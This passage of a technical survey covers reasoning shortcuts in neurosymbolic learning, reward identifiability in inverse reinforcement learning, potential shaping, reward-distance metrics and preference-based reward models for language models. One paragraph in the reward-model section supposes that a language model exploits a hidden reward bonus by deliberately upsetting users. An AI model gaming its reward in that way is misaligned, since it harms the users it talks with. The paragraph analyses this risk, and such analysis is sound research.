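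A scene in CLE4EVR contains two objects. In the version Xu analysed, each object has one of two colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes. The rule is that the objects must match in colour, shape and material. Here a solution is a complete description of a scene that satisfies the rule, and a shortcut is a wrong description that leads to the right answer. If we ignore size, there are 144 possible descriptions, and 12 of them satisfy the rule.

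To apply a single permutation to this task, one could number each attribute's values in the order the configuration file lists them, and pad the shorter lists so that every attribute has the values 0, 1 and 2. Colour and material have no real value numbered 2, so the permutation must leave 2 fixed and can only swap 0 and 1. This swap exchanges red with blue, rubber with metal and cubes with stars, all at once, and leaves toroids unchanged. The 12 solutions fall into six orbits of two. Of the 66 pairs of solutions, 60 lie in different orbits, so the symmetries do not explain 90.91 per cent of pairs.

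The rule does not distinguish toroids from the other shapes. Toroids stay fixed only because the file lists them last. When Xu reversed the list, cubes stayed fixed instead.

Xu's correction gives each position its own permutation. An automorphism is now a list (σ₁, …, σₙ), where σᵢ rearranges the values of position i only, and the whole list must turn every solution into a solution. In CLE4EVR, the two colour positions must use the same permutation, or matching colours would stop matching, and the same goes for shape and material. There are two ways to permute the colours, six for the shapes and two for the materials, which makes 24 automorphisms. They can turn any of the 12 solutions into any other, so the unexplained share is 0 per cent. Each correct description still has 11 alternatives, so the shortcuts remain, but they all come from symmetry.

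Xu, rather than Takemura and colleagues, produced the figure of 90.91 per cent. Xu padded the domains as the simplest way to make their definition apply, and does not dispute their counts of shortcuts. Answers other than 0 per cent are also defensible. An intermediate definition uses one permutation for each type of attribute, shared by both objects. It agrees with Xu's correction on the six positions above. Once we include size, which the rule does not constrain, the per-position definition still leaves no pairs unexplained, but the intermediate definition leaves 44.86 per cent unexplained because a shared permutation can't turn two objects of equal size into objects of different sizes.

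Which definition to use depends on whether the same network processes both objects. A shared network can only rename sizes in the same way for both, while separate networks could rename them differently. Xu also tested this distinction on trained models.

For some rules, symmetries leave many alternative solutions unexplained, even when each position can have its own permutation. Suppose a network reads two digits and gets only their product as feedback. If the product is 12, the possible pairs are (2, 6), (3, 4), (4, 3) and (6, 2), and relabelling can turn any of them into any other. If the product is 0, there are 19 possible pairs, which fall into three orbits: (0, 0), the nine pairs where only the first digit is 0, and the nine where only the second is. Turning (0, 5) into (5, 0) would require relabelling 0 as 5 in the first position. But 0 occurs there in ten solutions and 5 in only one,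 and an automorphism preserves such counts. When the product is 0, the symmetries leave 57.89 per cent of the pairs of distinct solutions unexplained.

In Kandinsky, a scene has three objects. Two must match in shape and colour, and the third must have a different shape. Xu found 162 solutions in six orbits, with 81.99 per cent of solution pairs unexplained. The automorphisms Xu used exchange only values, so none can turn a scene where objects 1 and 2 match into one where objects 1 and 3 match. When Xu also allowed objects to change places, the unexplained share fell to 44.72 per cent.

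### Yes-or-no concepts

When every concept is either present or absent, Xu gives an exact criterion for when symmetry explains all the wrongly learned concepts. A permutation of a concept's two values either flips the concept or leaves it alone, so each automorphism is a list of concepts to flip. Flipping at least one concept changes every description. Different automorphisms therefore turn a given solution into different solutions, and every orbit has exactly as many members as the group.

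The solutions therefore form a single orbit exactly when there are as many solutions as automorphisms. In that case, applying the flips in the group to any one solution gives all of them. Mathematicians call such a set an *affine coset*. More generally, with g automorphisms and m solutions, the unexplained share of pairs is 1 − (g − 1)/(m − 1).

The car must stop when *at least* one of the two concepts is present, so the solutions for "stop" are "pedestrian only", "red light only" and "both". These three solutions cannot form a single orbit, because the number of members in a group of flips is always a power of 2. No flip preserves the set either. Flipping both concepts, for example, turns "both" into "neither", which is not a solution. The symmetry group is therefore trivial and explains none of the alternatives. If the rule required *exactly* one concept, only the first two solutions would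 remain. Flipping both concepts would turn each into the other, so they would form an affine coset.

The example is supposed to illustrate a symmetry, and exchanging the words "pedestrian" and "red light" does leave the rule unchanged. But this exchange is not one of Xu's automorphisms, because it swaps two positions, and Xu's automorphisms change only the values within each position. Even if we allow the exchange, it does not relate "both" to the other two solutions.

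The driving benchmarks BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA show the same thing on a larger scale. They share a rule that determines the car's actions from 20 independent yes-or-no concepts. Of the roughly one million possible descriptions, 812,250 lead to the decision to stop and not turn. The symmetry group has only two members, so it leaves 99.9999 per cent of the pairs of these descriptions unexplained. Its one nontrivial member flips "follow", a concept that appears in the rule but never affects the outcome, so it cannot turn a report of pedestrians into a report of red lights.

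Takemura and colleagues say their key observation is that shortcuts arise from symmetries in the constraints. This is true of their sum and successor problems and of CLE4EVR. In the driving tasks, though, relabelling values accounts for almost none of the shortcuts. They exist mainly because so many different scenes require the same action that the action reveals little about the scene.

### Sudoku, addition and learning without labels

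Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Learning*, train networks without labels. For addition, the network receives images of sums with their answers, and a program checks whether the symbols the network outputs obey the rules of arithmetic.

Let G be the group of permutations of the symbols that never change the program's verdict, so that a sequence passes exactly when its relabelled version does. If a symbol s is alone in its orbit under G, no permutation in G can mislabel it. In the worst case, the network mislabels all the other symbols. If P(s) is the frequency of s, the error due to the task itself is therefore at most the sum of P(s) over the symbols that share an orbit with another symbol. This bound does not include errors from imperfect training.

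In Sudoku, any permutation of the nine digits turns a correct grid into another correct grid, so all nine digits are in one orbit and the bound on error is 100 per cent. A network could misread every digit and still pass every check, however many grids it was trained on. If training picked a permutation at random, each digit would have a one-in-nine chance of keeping its proper label. In general, the expected accuracy is the sum over s of P(s) divided by the size of the orbit of s. Jia and colleagues print this formula as the average *error*, but that cannot be right, because for addition the formula gives 100 per cent while their worst-case error is 0.

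There is some evidence that such failures happen. Jia and colleagues cite SATNet, a network with a built-in logic solver, which had been trained on images of Sudoku puzzles. Labels for the digits had leaked into its training, and without them its accuracy at recognizing digits fell as low as 0 per cent.

The bound assumes that the network misreads a given digit the same way in every cell. If it can misread each cell differently, there are many more alternatives, and permuting the digits accounts for few of them. Xu analysed a Sudoku with four rows and four digits and found 288 correct grids but only 24 automorphisms, which leaves 91.99 per cent of pairs unexplained.

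Addition has no such symmetry. Suppose some permutation of the ten digits keeps every correct sum correct, with answers written as two digits. We can work out what it does to each digit:

1. From 0 + 0 = 00, the new label x for 0 must satisfy x + x = 11x, so x is 0.
2. From 5 + 5 = 10, the new label for 1 must be the first digit of a sum of two digits. That can only be 0 or 1, and 0 is taken, so 1 stays 1.
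3. From 1 + 1 = 02, 2 stays 2. From 1 + 2 = 03, 3 stays 3, and so on up to 9.

Every digit is alone in its orbit, and the bound is 0 per cent.

However, G contains only permutations, and a network can also merge symbols. If it reads every image as 0, every sum becomes 0 + 0 = 00 and passes. Similarly, Jia and colleagues had networks identify chess pieces from their moves, and since a queen can make any move that a rook or a bishop can, a network could label all three as queens. To prevent this, they adjusted the network's output so that each symbol appears about as often as it should. This would not help with Sudoku, because every digit appears exactly nine times in a completed grid.

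With this adjustment, Jia and colleagues tested two versions of their method on addition in number bases from 2 to 10. Before any correction at test time, accuracy was above 97 per cent in 15 of the 18 cases. But it was only 41 per cent for one version in base 3 and 49 per cent for the other in base 10, so training can fail to find the right labels even when the rules determine them.

### Tasks with symbols the agent cannot identify

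The same ambiguity can affect an agent's goal. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) puts an agent in a *Minecraft*-inspired grid world that contains a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. The agent's task is a logical formula about what must happen over time, for example that the agent must visit the pickaxe, the door and the lava at least once each, in any order. The agent isn't told what the formula's symbols refer to and has to learn this from its rewards, which rise as it gets closer to completing the task.

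There are five symbols, including one for an empty cell. A mapping α replaces each symbol with one of the five, and two symbols may share a replacement. A symbol is *ungroundable* if some α changes it but applying α to the formula gives a logically equivalent formula. Umili and colleagues call such an α an *unremovable* reasoning shortcut, because the agent could not rule it out even by observing every possible sequence of events.

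In the example, the reward depends only on how many of the three required things the agent has visited. We can therefore permute the pickaxe, the door and the lava in six ways. For each permutation, we can map the gem and the empty cell each to either the gem or the empty cell, which gives four choices. So 24 of the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible mappings fit, including the correct one, and all five symbols are ungroundable.

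If the task is to visit the pickaxe, then the door, and never touch the lava, only four mappings fit. The required order distinguishes the pickaxe from the door, and the prohibition identifies the lava. Only the gem and the empty cell remain ungroundable, because they play no part in the task.

Umili and colleagues found the same pattern in the tasks they tested. An average of 27 mappings fitted each task that only required visits, some of them in a set order, compared with 6 for each task that also had things to avoid. Their algorithm finds these mappings by starting with all 3,125 and testing them on longer and longer sequences of events, discarding any that would give a different reward. This took less than a second on average, while checking every mapping for logical equivalence took about seven minutes.

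An unremovable shortcut is harmless in the task that produces it. If the task is to visit the pickaxe, the door and the lava in any order, an agent that mistakes the door for the lava and the lava for the door still earns full reward. The mistake matters only if someone reuses the symbols in another task. For example, if the agent were told to reach the door and avoid the lava, it would walk into the lava.

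## Reward functions that produce the same behaviour

Constraints can leave open what an agent's symbols refer to. Even when the referents are agreed, the goal can be ambiguous, because different rewards for the same states and actions can lead to the same behaviour. The extreme case is a reward of 0 for everything. Every policy then earns the same total and is therefore optimal, so any behaviour is consistent with the agent having no preferences.

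This complicates *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the task formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), wrote that a large set of reward functions make the observed policy optimal, which they called degeneracy. They suggested picking one that makes the observed policy stand out as much as possible from the alternatives. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the behaviour is equally consistent with a reward that is zero everywhere.

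Amin and Singh point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that no single experiment can show that an agent's reward is not constant. An agent with a constant reward may do anything, including exactly what an agent with strong preferences would do.

### Potential shaping

An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so engineers often want to change the reward function without changing the goal. They can add a bonus for progress, but this can lead to unintended behaviour. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

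Klassen's simplified version is a row of places with a goal at the end worth 100. Each step along the row gives a reward of −1, and each step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 and a step back loses 1, for a net gain of 1, so without discounting the agent earns more by going back and forth forever than by finishing.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. We give each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and make the bonus the change in potential. If the potential rises by 3 with each step forward, then a step back loses 3, and going back and forth gains nothing. With a discount γ, the new reward for moving from s to s′ by action a is

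R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is 0 once the episode has ended. This is potential shaping.

To see why it is harmless, add up the bonuses along a trajectory that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The step at time t contributes γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)), so the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first term is 0 if the episode has ended, and shrinks to 0 if the episode never ends, because γ is less than 1 and Φ is bounded. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every trajectory from s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change where it starts, so shaping does not affect its choices.

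Suppose an agent starts in state A. Going left ends the episode with a reward of 1. Going right gives no reward and leads to state B, where the next step ends the episode with a reward of 2. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 in B and 0 elsewhere.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left from A | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Right from A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Leaving B | 2 | 2 + 0 − 5 = −3 |

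Going left returns 1 under both reward functions. Going right returns 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under the first and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−3) = 1.8 under the second. Someone who read the shaped rewards as preferences would conclude that the agent likes reaching B and dislikes leaving it. The original rewards give 0 for reaching B and 2 for leaving it, yet the two agents behave identically. If we also set Φ(A) to 3, both returns fall by 3, to −2 and −1.2, so the difference between them is still 0.8.

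Adding the same constant c to every reward is a case of potential shaping if the task never ends. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10c in every state gives a bonus of −9c + 10c = c at each step. In a task that ends, adding a constant can change the goal, because the potential Φ must drop to 0 at the end. If we subtract 1 from all three rewards in the example, going left returns 0 and going right, which is longer and incurs the penalty twice, returns −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, so the agent should now go left.

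Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, potential shaping and multiplying all the rewards by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed not to make a suboptimal policy look best.

Equivalent rewards can differ in how easy they are to learn from. Klassen notes that learning is easy if the potential of each state equals the best return available from it. In the example, Φ(A) would be 1.8 and Φ(B) would be 2. Going left then earns −0.8, while going right and leaving B each earn 0, so even an agent that looks only one step ahead will go right. The guarantee is about which policies are best, and an agent whose training stops early may not have found one.

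### Changes that are harmless in one environment

If we know the environment, we can change the reward in more ways without affecting behaviour. Suppose the way to B is slippery, so that an agent going right reaches B with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips, which ends the episode with no reward. Going right now has an expected return of 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26, still better than 1. If we add 3 to the reward for reaching B and subtract 7 from the reward for slipping, the expected return changes by 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0, so an agent that maximizes its expected return has no reason to act differently.

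Two reward functions differ by what Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*, where S′ is the next state, if every action in every state has the same expected immediate reward under both. The reward for an impossible move can be anything, because a move with zero probability doesn't affect the expected reward. For example, we could add a million to the reward for moving from B back to A without changing any expected reward, as long as no action makes that move. If the transition probabilities changed, the expected rewards under the two functions could differ. Redistribution is only possible when rewards depend on the next state, and not just on the current state and action.

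A much larger class of changes preserves only the optimal policies. To construct one, Skalse and colleagues choose any function Ψ of the states to serve as the new best return from each state. They then choose new rewards R₂ so that, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a was an optimal action in s under the old rewards. E stands for the average over possible next states S′. In words, each action that used to be optimal must achieve the new best return, and every other action must fall short of it by some amount, however large or small. These are the *optimality-preserving transformations*. They include potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling.

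In the version of the example without slipping, if we keep the rewards of 0 for going right and 2 for leaving B, going right stays optimal as long as going left is worth less than 1.8. If we only know that going right is optimal, we can't tell whether going left would be almost as good or far worse. Suppose A also has a trapdoor that ends the episode with a reward of 0.5. Going left is better than the trapdoor under the original rewards, but an optimality-preserving transformation can reverse their order.

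Skalse and Abate show that, except in environments with only one state and two actions, some pairs of reward functions have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. They also show that two reward functions rank *all* policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling. The full ranking matters if we train a new agent on the inferred reward, because training may stop at a policy that is good but not optimal.

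### What behaviour leaves open

A record of optimal behaviour may show all the optimal actions in each state, as it would if the agent sometimes took each of them. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a record determines the reward up to an optimality-preserving transformation. This rules out the zero reward in our example, since an agent with zero reward would sometimes go left. But if the agent breaks ties by some rule, the record may show only one of several optimal actions. The zero reward is then possible again, and Skalse and Abate show that this kind of record does not always determine even which policies are optimal.

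People make mistakes, and the two usual models of imperfect behaviour leave much less open. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses better actions more often. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best expected return after taking that action and β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. With β = 1, the agent in our example goes right with probability

exp(1.8) / (exp(1.8) + exp(1)) ≈ 0.69.

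An observer who knows β can calculate the difference of 0.8 between the two returns from the 69 per cent figure. If going left were worth −100, the agent would practically never do it. Doubling the rewards would raise the figure to 83 per cent, so the observer can now detect scaling. An observer who does not know β still cannot, because an agent with twice the rewards and half the β behaves in the same way.

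The second model is an agent that maximizes its expected return plus a bonus for *entropy*, the unpredictability of its actions. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational agent, it values the chance to be unpredictable later. Suppose B had two exits, each worth 2. The Boltzmann-rational agent would still go right 69 per cent of the time, because the best return from B is unchanged. With a bonus weight of 1, the entropy-maximizing agent would go right 81 per cent of the time, because choosing at random between the exits adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the value of being in B.

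Skalse and colleagues prove that both kinds of policy determine the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. For the entropy-maximizing agent, the proof is short if rewards depend only on the current state and the action. Let V(s) be the agent's best total from s, including the entropy bonuses, again with a weight of 1. Its policy π satisfies

log π(a | s) = R(s, a) + γE[V(S′)] − V(s).

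Suppose that two reward functions R₁ and R₂, with best totals V₁ and V₂, give the same policy. The left-hand side is then the same for both. Subtracting one equation from the other and writing Φ for V₁ − V₂ gives

R₂(s, a) − R₁(s, a) = γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s),

which is potential shaping, averaged over the next state.

Economists found this result first. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits it to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on *dynamic discrete choice* models, in which people's decisions look random because they depend on circumstances the researcher cannot see. Kang proves that if those circumstances follow a suitable distribution, the model is the same as that of the entropy-maximizing agent.

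Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state. If we set the rewards for going left and for leaving B to 0, the observed 69 per cent implies a reward of 0.8 for going right. Kang calls this a normalization because the model can still explain all the behaviour it could before. It selects one of the equivalent reward functions but gives no evidence that the agent has that one. Here the original rewards were 1, 0 and 2, and we can recover only the number 0.8 from the behaviour.

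All of this assumes that we know the agent's policy in every state. If we only watch it act, we learn nothing about states it cannot reach and, if it is optimal, little about states it chooses to avoid. Suppose going left led to a building full of rooms. If the agent never goes there, the rewards inside could be almost anything, as long as they don't make entering worthwhile.

### Returns, comparisons and lotteries

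We can also infer a reward from people's evaluations of trajectories instead of from an agent's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that if people report the exact return of every complete trajectory, the reward is determined except on moves that the agent can never reach and up to potential shaping in which Φ is 0 at every starting state. Our first example uses this kind of shaping. Setting Φ(B) to 5 changes neither return, so someone who scores only complete trajectories cannot tell whether the agent earned its 1.8 on arriving in B or on leaving it.

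It is easier for people to say which of two trajectories is better. A common model of such comparisons assumes that they make more mistakes when the returns are close. If the returns are G₁ and G₂, the probability that a person prefers the second trajectory is

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

Subtracting the same number from both returns doesn't change the comparison, so Φ no longer has to be 0 at the starting states, only the same at all of them. Otherwise, these comparisons determine as much as the exact returns do.

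People who sometimes make mistakes are more informative than people who never do, because the frequency of their mistakes measures the size of the difference in reward between two options. A perfect judge always prefers going right to going left, whether the difference is 0.8 or 80, so perfect comparisons give only the order. A judge who follows the formula with β = 1 prefers going right 69 per cent of the time when the difference is 0.8 and practically always when it is 80.

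When outcomes are uncertain, their order may not be enough to determine the best action. On the slippery route, the possible returns are 0 for slipping, 1 for going left and 1.8 for reaching B and leaving it. Going right has an expected return of 1.26, so it is better than going left. If going left were worth 1.5, a perfect judge would still rank the three outcomes in the same order, but going left would be the better action.

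Noisy comparisons have this advantage only if the noise has the right form and there is enough data. A judge who picks the wrong trajectory 10 per cent of the time, whatever the difference, reveals only the order. Under the formula, a judge makes one mistake in about 22,000 comparisons when the difference is 10, so an ordinary data set could not distinguish a difference of 10 from one of 20. In practice, noise is therefore informative mainly when the difference is small.

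We can also learn the sizes of differences by asking a perfect judge about *lotteries*, in which chance decides which trajectory occurs. Suppose we offer a choice between going left for certain and a gamble that gives the 1.8 trajectory with probability p and otherwise nothing. The judge is indifferent when 1.8p = 1, or p ≈ 0.56. This fixes the ratio between the two returns but not their scale, since doubling both leaves p unchanged. Skalse and colleagues derive their result from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that choices between lotteries determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit.

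Finally, people can compare *fragments*, which are stretches of a trajectory as short as a single step. This reveals potential shaping, because they can compare the step from A to B with doing nothing. The two are equally good under the original rewards, but the step is worth 4.5 under the shaped rewards. The table summarizes the results. Impossible moves are those no action can produce, and unreachable moves also include those that start from a state the agent can never reach.

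| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any optimality-preserving transformation |
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximizing policy | Potential shaping; successor redistribution |
| Returns of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at every start; rewards for unreachable moves |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal Φ at every start; rewards for unreachable moves |
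| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | The same as for noisy comparisons, and positive scaling |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least the same as for lotteries |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible moves |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling; rewards for impossible moves; more in some environments |

The "more" in the last row can be considerable. In some environments, it includes any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero rewards at zero. For noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories, Skalse and colleagues found only a lower bound on the ambiguity. Skalse later proved that if the comparisons include even trajectories that the environment makes impossible, and γ is at least 0.5, they determine the reward up to positive scaling and potential shaping with equal Φ at every starting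 state. Perfect judges don't reveal how much better one trajectory is than another, but asking them about enough different cases can make up for much of this missing information.

### Ordering the sources

One source f is *no more ambiguous* than another source g if any two reward functions that produce the same data under f also produce the same data under g. This is the case whenever we can compute g's data from f's. For example, the reward function determines the best expected return after each action, these returns determine the Boltzmann-rational policy, and that policy determines the optimal actions, since they are the ones the agent takes most often. Each object in this chain is at least as ambiguous as the one before it, so if one is too ambiguous for some purpose, everything we could compute from it is too.

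Some pairs of sources cannot be ranked by how much they narrow down the reward. Suppose one source gives the best expected return after each action, and another gives the returns of complete trajectories. Setting Φ(B) to 5 changes the value of leaving B from 2 to −3, which only the first source reveals. Redistributing the reward on the slippery route changes the returns of the trajectories but not the expected return of any action, so only the second source reveals it. Together, the two sources narrow down the reward more than either does alone.

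The earlier test of whether a source's ambiguity is harmless for an application uses the same relation, because it requires the source to be no more ambiguous than the application. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources pass if the aim is to act optimally in the environment that produced the data, though noiseless comparisons can fail, as the slippery route shows. For ranking all policies, Boltzmann-rational behaviour, entropy-maximizing behaviour, exact returns, noisy comparisons and lotteries are each sufficient, but optimal behaviour generally is not. Almost every source in the table fails if we want the rewards for individual steps.

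So infinitely many reward functions can fit the data without doing harm. These results assume that the data come from the observer's model, that the data are unlimited, and that the environment stays the same. Human behaviour is unlikely to satisfy the first assumption exactly.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

In practice, an inferred reward will rarely be exactly equivalent to the true one, so it would help to measure how much they differ. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading. The Euclidean distance between the original rewards (1, 0, 2) and the shaped rewards (1, 4.5, −3) is about 6.7, although both lead to the same optimal behaviour. Raising the original reward for going left from 1 to 3 changes the optimal behaviour to going left, but the distance from the original is only 2.

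Skalse and Abate describe a family of measures, called STARC metrics, that avoid this. They first remove potential shaping and successor redistribution by replacing every reward function with a standard representative of its class. One way is to pick a policy, calculate the expected return V(s) from each state under that policy, and use V as the potential. With the policy that always goes right:

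- The original rewards have V(A) = 1.8 and V(B) = 2, and become (−0.8, 0, 0).
- The shaped rewards have V(A) = 1.8 and V(B) = −3, and also become (−0.8, 0, 0).
- The rewards with 3 for going left have V(A) = 1.8 and V(B) = 2, and become (1.2, 0, 0).

Next, dividing each result by its size removes positive scaling and gives (−1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The first two are now identical, and the third points in the opposite direction.

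Skalse and Abate prove that the distance between two reward functions is 0 exactly when they rank all policies the same way. They also prove that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from switching to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high as the old one. They measure this loss by the true reward, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for the inferred reward to be safe to use, at least in the same environment.

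### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models often train a *reward model* on human comparisons. People see a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and say which response is better. The reward model gives each response a score r(x, y), and training adjusts the scores so that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

matches the choices people make. If we add some number f(x) to the score of every response to x, it cancels in the difference. The comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to a term that depends on the prompt, and this term can be different for every prompt.

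This is more ambiguity than the table lists for noisy comparisons of complete trajectories. If the prompt is the starting state and each word of the response is a step, potential shaping lowers the total score by Φ(x). In the table, Φ must be the same at every start because the trajectories being compared can have different starts. Here the two responses always answer the same prompt, so Φ can differ between prompts.

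Suppose a reward model gives two poems scores of 2 and 1, and two answers to a question about tax scores of −1 and −2. A second model gives the poems −1 and −2, and the tax answers 2 and 1. Both predict that people will prefer the better poem, and the better tax answer, 73 per cent of the time. Comparisons of responses to the same prompt therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

The usual next step is to train the language model to earn high scores without straying far from a reference model π_ref. The training objective is the expected score minus α times a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The best policy for this objective is

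π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the scores multiplies both exp(r(x, y)/α) and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/α), so the policy does not change. For this purpose the ambiguity is harmless.

Direct preference optimization, a training method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes advantage of this. Solving the equation for the score gives

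r(x, y) = α log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + α log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we substitute this score into the formula for comparisons, leaving only the probabilities of the language model and the reference model. Developers can therefore fit the language model to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. In effect, the method selects the score for which Z(x) is 1 from each class of equivalent scores.

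Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for learning from demonstrations over many steps. For any policy with bounded log-probabilities, they set the reward to α times the log-probability of each action. An agent that maximizes this reward plus α times its policy's entropy follows exactly that policy, and the highest expected total it can achieve is 0 from every state. Any such policy, however poor, is therefore optimal for some reward when the entropy term is included. Inferring a reward of this form is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the demonstrations.

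The prompt-dependent term matters when someone compares scores across prompts. If a developer keeps only the responses that score above 0, they will keep the poems under the first reward model in the example and the tax answers under the second. The developer can use average scores to compare two language models on the same prompts, but not to find out which kind of prompt a model handles better.

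A more serious case arises when the model's own replies affect the next prompt, as in a conversation, where each prompt includes everything said so far. Suppose people only compare alternative replies to the same conversation, and the reward model adds a bonus of 5 whenever the user is upset. The comparisons cannot reveal this bonus, and it does no harm if training treats each reply separately. But if training adds up the scores over a whole conversation, the language model can earn the extra 5 by upsetting the user early on. Unlike the bonuses in potential shaping, this bonus does not cancel from one turn to the next.

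## Trading goals against beliefs and rationality

The results in the previous section assume that we know how an agent turns its goals into actions, for instance that it always acts optimally or that it makes mistakes at a known rate. Without this knowledge, we can infer far less from its behaviour. Someone who loses badly at chess may have wanted to win and played poorly, or wanted to lose and played well. A perfect maximizer of a reward R and a perfect minimizer of −R make the same moves in every position, so we cannot distinguish them however many games we observe.

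### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1. The *planner* p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer in this model knows π completely, including what the agent would do in states it never reaches, so watching for longer would reveal nothing new.

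They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof is easy, because one such planner returns π whatever the reward, but the theorem means that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

For example, an agent chooses once between left and right, and its reward favours left, favours right or is indifferent. A planner assigns a choice to each of these three rewards, so there are 2³ = 8 planners and 24 planner-reward pairs. If the agent goes right, 12 pairs remain, four for each reward. An observer who thought all the planners equally likely has therefore learned nothing about the agent's reward.

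Armstrong and Mindermann then apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to a helper who must act on the agent's behalf. For any policy the helper adopts, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could. Suppose the helper must order tea or coffee for someone, and each drink may be worth anything from −1 to 1. The largest possible loss is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other rule guarantees less.

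### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy π:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of 0 for everything
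- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

The first agent wants nothing, the second wants to do exactly what it does, and the third hates everything it does. All three are very simple, given π:

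1. Any program for a compatible pair becomes a program for π if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. A program for π becomes a program for any of the degenerate pairs with another short addition.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a few bits of the simplest compatible pair.

A similar argument applies to the chess player. For any planner p, define its negative by −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with π, then so is (−p, −R), because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Two minus signs add very little code, so a person's true goal and its exact opposite are almost equally simple.

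These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-letter name. They also allow a difference of a few bits. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so a difference of 10 bits gives odds of 1,024 to 1. But the argument doesn't show which of the two opposite goals would get the advantage.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A realistic planner must specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects the price a person will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals change their minds about which choices are rational. If the conjecture is right, describing the true pair requires many decisions that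 π does not settle.

This conjecture is the weakest part of the case. The shortest description of a planet's path contains a law of motion and a starting position as separate parts, and the shortest program for a person's behaviour might likewise contain their goals and biases separately. The true pair would then be about as simple as π, and might even be simpler than the degenerate pairs, by the few bits they add to π. The reversed pair would still be almost as simple as the true one, because it also adds only a few bits.

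Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs still have low complexity if the measure also counts a program's running time, provided that the planner can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs above. But one could get around this requirement by using the first pair in some states and the second in the rest, which spreads the complexity between planner and reward.

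### How much a few assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that we cannot derive from observation. People evidently make them, since they often agree about what someone wants and where that person went wrong.

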